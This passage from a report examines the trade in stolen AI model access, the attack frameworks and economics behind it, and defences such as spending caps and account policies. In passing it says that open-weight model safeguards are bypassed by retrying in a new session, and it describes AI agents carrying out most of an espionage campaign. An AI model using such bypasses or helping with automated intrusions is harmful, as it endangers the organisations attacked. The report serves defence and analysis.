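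The timing suggests that the frameworks contributed more to the rise than resold access did. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Criminals had been reselling stolen model access since at least 2024, so the trade alone can't explain an increase that began in autumn 2026.

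The NCSC officials stressed the frameworks, naming ARTEX as the one attracting most attention. They said such tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Martin's November article adds that the FBI had warned of criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, and that attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. An attacker with a new framework has more use for a model, so the spread of these tools could increase demand for resold access even if resold access did not start the rise.

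Two other reports connect stolen access to attacks more directly. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a case in which, the security company Bitsight reports, stolen keys are powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. This is close to the evidence that Hultquist's claim needs. But a forum listing shows that people can buy the tool, not how many organisations they have attacked with it. The keys could also come from the tool's seller or the buyer's own thefts, in which case the attacker would not need an LLM Mixer.

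The second report, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026), describes a much larger operation that took 10 days and was mostly paid for by victims. If the victims' bills were for model use, this case shows that stolen access can support a very large attack. But attackers who use keys they stole themselves don't buy from resellers, so closing every underground shop would not affect them. Better protection of keys, which Hultquist recommended, might stop them.

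Automated attacks may also help supply the trade. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes how Amazon's decoy servers recorded attackers using ARTEX against AI applications open to the internet. The attackers wanted the keys those applications use to reach model providers. Like other evidence from decoys, this shows what the attackers were looking for but not whether they sold or used any keys.

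On this evidence, some attackers do run their tools on stolen access. How many of them bought it remains unknown.

### Whether attackers could manage without it

An attacker who lost access to stolen keys could open an ordinary account, perhaps under a false name, and pay for it or use free trial credits. The two China-linked groups in Google's May tracker were preparing to do this on a large scale. At $5 a target, the list price would be a minor expense for anyone attacking valuable companies. The main drawback is that the provider can see a pattern of misuse and close the account.

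Attackers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which they can run without a provider watching. Loui said many attackers use older open models, such as China's DeepSeek, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". If the model refuses a request, they start a new session and try again. He argued that a good harness, the software that guides a model and manages its memory and tools, can make even these models effective for hacking.

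Newer open-weight models are much closer to the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found a larger gap in hacking skills. Its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) implies that the best open-weight model in October could do roughly what the best closed model could do in March or April.

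Attackers were already doing serious damage with closed models before then. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, agents did most of the tactical work. By Epoch AI's estimate, an attacker could have downloaded a model of similar ability by the spring of 2026. Benchmarks can't measure exactly how well a model would do in a real break-in, but a gap this short makes it hard to argue that automated attacks depend on stolen frontier access.

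Running a large open-weight model still costs money. At the $50 an hour used earlier for a server with eight GPUs, a 90-minute attack costs $75 if the server does nothing else. If the server can handle 50 attacks at once, each costs $1.50. To keep the cost per attack low, an attacker therefore needs either enough work to keep the server busy or the use of someone else's server. The suspected Chinese operators of UNC6508 seem to have used someone else's. Hultquist's advice covers stolen computing power as well as stolen keys, so better security could also make open-weight models more expensive for attackers to run, although they would still have the models.

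#### Paying for the stronger model

Attackers might still want the best closed model, even with a good free one available. A gap of a few months may matter a great deal if the latest models can do something that earlier ones could not. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

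Extending the earlier example shows when a stronger model is worth buying. Suppose an open-weight model costs $0.50 a target and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, while a frontier model costs $5 at list price and succeeds three times in 1,000. If each success brings in $1,000, the attacker earns $0.50 a target with the open model and loses $2 with the frontier model. A 97% discount makes the frontier model more profitable, at $2.85 a target. If each success brings in $10,000, the frontier model is more profitable even at list price, earning $25 a target compared with $9.50 for the open model.

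In this example, stolen access changes which model the attacker uses only when the targets are worth fairly little. For valuable targets, the attacker would pay full price if the provider allowed it. Stolen access may matter more there as a way to get around bans and identity checks, or to reach a model offered only to selected customers. The hackers who targeted METR in May 2026 may have wanted that kind of access.

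Evidence that attackers insist on the strongest models is mixed. The thief whose requests Wiz traced asked for Claude Fable 5.1 before settling for an Opus model. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found attackers using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

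That could mean cheaper models were good enough. It could also mean that attackers had not yet had time to switch, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, or that those who had switched were better at hiding. Anthropic also selected these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common each model was among attackers.

Removing stolen access would probably most affect attackers who target huge numbers of low-value victims and need a frontier model to succeed. Attackers with lucrative targets could afford ordinary accounts, and those whose targets have simple, well-known flaws could use an open-weight model. The NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's attacks were new, which suggests that many of the attackers they had seen did not need a frontier model.

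## Countermeasures, and the evidence that they work

Google based the advice in its 2 November report on thefts that Mandiant had investigated. Investigators can often tell which measure would have blocked a thief's method, but not whether the thief would then have tried another. Accounts of defences stopping a thief are rarer, because companies seldom call in investigators after a failed attack.

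### Before the theft

Sugue reports that Google recommends scanning code for exposed secrets. Scanning would have helped the companies whose API keys one group collected from public GitHub repositories, but only if they had also cancelled the keys, something LiteLLM's makers failed to do. Scanning code can't find a key that malware has copied from a developer's computer.

For years Google told customers to put their Google Maps keys in the public code of their websites. Google began letting those keys reach its Gemini models about three years ago, a researcher told O'Ryan Johnson (2026) in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*. A scanner would find such a key, but its owner would have no reason to think it dangerous. Restricting the key to Maps would have prevented its misuse. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a customer wrote that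 Google would not fully enforce restrictions until 19 June 2026, nine days after a thief ran up a $14,000 bill for the family's tyre shop in Brazil.

Phishing-resistant login uses a device that responds only to the genuine site, so a fake page can't capture a usable login. It would not have stopped UNC6993's fake portal, which collected session data after people had logged in. Duggan therefore also recommends teaching people that a page asking them to paste in session data is an attempt to steal from them. Phishing-resistant login also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen API key.

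Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. If the service account key UNC6993 used had not allowed permission changes, the group could not have used it to grant itself access to a model API. Narrow permissions help less when the stolen credential belongs to a program that needs model access. For such programs, Google advises restricting each key to particular models and a set amount of use.

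#### Switching AI services off

The evidence is better for blocking AI services that a company doesn't use. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes an intruder who, in November 2024, held a stolen credential with administrator rights over a company's Amazon account. When requests to Bedrock failed, the intruder created a new user with permission to use Bedrock and tried to accept the terms for specific models, but an organisation-wide policy blocked both that step and further requests. Attempts with two more new users also failed.

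AWS's *Resource Hijacking* recommends this kind of policy, which limits what anyone in an account can do. That account's administrator can't override it. Wiz describes only one intruder, but the policy worked against them even though they already had extensive access and kept trying.

The security company Red Canary considers that such policies can eliminate the risk "barring total account takeover", since someone who controls the organisation's central account could remove the policy. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a November 2025 incident in which an attacker, helped by an LLM, went from leaked credentials to full administrator rights in eight minutes. But the intruder in Wiz's case also had administrator rights, which did not get them past the policy.

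A company that uses Bedrock has to let some people and programs use it, and a thief can steal their credentials. The policy also doesn't cover keys bought directly from a model developer. Duggan also mentions that attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts. Rules covering only the victims' projects would not have applied to the attackers' projects.

### Alerts and hard caps

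An alert when someone first enables an AI service would have exposed the intruders who turned on Bedrock or the Gemini API at companies that had never used them. Google advises treating such an event as a critical incident, and Duggan reports that Google lists the log entries to watch for on the three largest clouds. The alert can't help a company whose staff use the service every day, but that company could look for the tiny requests thieves use to test keys.

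A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount, but the spending continues until somebody acts. With a hard cap, the provider refuses further requests once spending reaches the limit. In the Jet Night case, the charges averaged $125,000 an hour if they all fell within eight hours. At that rate, an owner who stops the theft four hours after an alert faces a bill of $500,000. An enforced cap of $5,000 a day would limit that day's loss to about $5,000, but the company's own software would also lose access to the model until the next day.

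Those figures assume that the cap works instantly. In practice the provider needs time to add up the charges:

loss under a cap ≈ cap + (spending per hour × delay in hours)

Google introduced spending caps for the Gemini API in AI Studio, its site for developers, on 16 March 2026, according to PPC Land. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the caps take effect after a delay of about 10 minutes and that customers are responsible for charges in that time. In July, Google added caps to its main cloud billing system as a public preview. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promised that these would take effect "within minutes", whereas ordinary billing data can take hours. G-gen, a Google Cloud partner, tested them that month and reported in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) ("Preventing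 unintended charges with spend cap budgets") that the alerts arrived and the service stopped at the limit.

Amazon's spend limits are newer. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary of Amazon's terms, dates the sign-up option that includes them to 17 August 2026. AWS is still releasing them to a limited number of customers. When spending reaches the monthly limit, AWS pauses the whole project, but it doesn't specify how quickly. AWS designed the limits for experiments and learning, so the busy commercial accounts that thieves value most may not have them.

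Other Amazon customers can build their own automatic cutoff. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how to make a budget alert trigger a program that blocks access to models, but the alert depends on billing data, which arrives late. Celikkanat's *AWS Budgets' Multi-Hour Delay Fails to Catch Rapid Bedrock Cost Spikes* warns that the delay can be eight hours or more. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* offers one version that acts after about an hour and another that acts almost immediately by reading the request log instead of the bill.

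The next table shows how much a thief could spend beyond the cap during these delays. It includes a slower theft of $100,000 a day because $125,000 an hour is probably too high even for Jet Night's victim.

| Delay | Where it might arise | Extra loss at $100,000 a day | Extra loss at $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Google's caps in AI Studio | $700 | $20,800 |
| 1 hour | A customer-built stop on Bedrock that uses billing data | $4,200 | $125,000 |
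| 8 hours | Amazon's budget alerts, according to Celikkanat | $33,300 | $1,000,000 |

OpenAI also offers hard caps on API spending. Torii, a software company, reports that OpenAI removed them earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. Torii adds that each provider can cap only the spending it bills. A company that keeps five providers' keys in one gateway therefore needs a cap with each provider.

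#### Gaps in the caps

Google's cloud caps and Amazon's spend limits are monthly, so a company that normally spends $5,000 a day needs a cap of at least $150,000. A thief who struck on the first of the month and spent $125,000 an hour could use all of it in 72 minutes.

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project, so a company is unlikely to have set one for an AI service it has never used. The caps also leave rented servers running, so they would not stop the theft of GPU time. If a customer lifts a cap after it has stopped the service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. A customer who mistakes theft for heavy legitimate use and lifts the cap without raising the amount could therefore face unlimited charges for the rest of the month.

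Quotas for individual models can fill some of these gaps. A company that only uses a cheap text model could set its video generation quota to zero, so a thief with its key would have less to sell. But a separate quota for each service account would not stop the intruder who kept creating new accounts to avoid rate limits.

Even when a spending cap works, an attacker can use a stolen key up to the limit. At the earlier illustrative price of $5 a target, a $5,000 daily cap still allows attacks on 1,000 targets a day.

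#### The price of stopping work

Spending caps sometimes block legitimate customers, and sometimes fail to stop unauthorized use. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) describes a customer who lost access to Gemini for at least 15 hours after spending less than half that amount. *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026) reports more than eight days of errors after a customer had spent about $250 of a $2,000 allowance. *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* reports charges of €1,006.55 despite a €600 limit. A 10-minute delay would explain that overrun only if the thief was spending about €2,400 an hour.

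These complaints come from Google's support forum, where customers whose caps worked have no reason to post. They show that the caps can fail in both directions, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a pause stops everything in the project, including software unrelated to AI. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the project's data. One optional early control can also delete a customised model, which the customer would have to retrain. A business may reasonably choose alerts instead if it earns more from an hour of service than it fears losing to a thief.

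Alerts have failed too. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes a customer whose own use of Claude, not theft, ran up $30,141 on Bedrock in April while the customer was using Amazon's detector for unusual costs. The detector may not have covered Claude then. *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (FinOps Weekly, 2026) reports that Amazon extended it to other companies' models on Bedrock only in August.

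### Who should bear the loss

Google told O'Ryan Johnson that the problem affects the whole industry and that most cases begin with credentials customers accidentally exposed. VPN Central's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* reports that support staff cited "shared responsibility" when the three developers in Mexico disputed their $82,000 bill. Under that principle, the provider protects its own systems and customers protect their credentials.

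Google blocks keys from using the Gemini API when it knows they have leaked. It also suspended the project of the customer who wrote *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*. By then, the charges had reached $1,900. Google explained that someone had apparently hijacked the project and that the customer's organisation might have published the credentials.

Customers respond that Google let the spending continue. Rod Danan, whose company had never paid Google more than $50 a month for maps, received an alert in March 2026 about a $3,000 charge. He shut off the service within minutes, but the total had already reached $10,138, almost all for video and images. Danan had published his key because he was following Google's instructions. Google initially found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund.

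Default spending limits are part of the same dispute. One customer told O'Ryan Johnson that a cap should have stopped any bill above $250. Google can raise such a limit to as much as $100,000 without asking the customer, once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. This avoids interrupting service for a growing business, but if that total includes fraudulent charges, a thief's spending could help raise the limit.

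After the article appeared, Google refunded Danan and the other customer named in it, but kept the automatic increases. Publicity may have helped them get the refunds. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* is another customer's account of waiting two months without a decision.

Customers who leak an ordinary key could have prevented the theft more easily than anyone else, which is a good reason for them to bear some of the loss. Automatic refunds would also give them less reason to be careful and attract false claims, because a thief's requests can look like the customer's own. But only the provider can set default limits and shorten the delay in its billing data. Tom's Hardware reports that one of the Mexican developers argued that Google should freeze an account when its use jumps abnormally. A provider would have more reason to do so if it had to absorb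 losses above a customer's normal spending. The case for making customers pay is weakest for the Maps keys, because Google changed what a published key could do.

### Action against resellers

Account bans have little effect on a gateway with a pool of stolen credentials. They have more effect on resellers that open their own accounts, because those resellers have to register again. Even so, Anthropic's bans have not kept people in China from using Claude.

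Closing a gateway cuts off all its customers at once and may give investigators its records. But the software is free, so an operator who still has credentials can rent another server. Jet Night had a Telegram channel for announcing outages and could use it to give subscribers a new address.

Duggan reports that Google published the web addresses of two resale services. Companies can use the addresses to block the services on their own networks and to find employees who buy from them. Blocking does not stop a gateway from using a company's stolen key, because those requests never pass through the company's network.

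A lawsuit can reach the people behind a service. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 may have damaged that group, but it did not stop the wider trade. Kasada recorded a steep rise in sales of stolen AI accounts in early 2026.

The evidence on shutting down resellers is weaker than the evidence on caps and policies. To judge whether a shutdown worked, an investigator would need to know how long the service stayed closed, where its customers went and whether prices rose elsewhere. It is unclear from Jet Night's outage notices whether victims cancelled their keys, providers closed the accounts or a server broke down.
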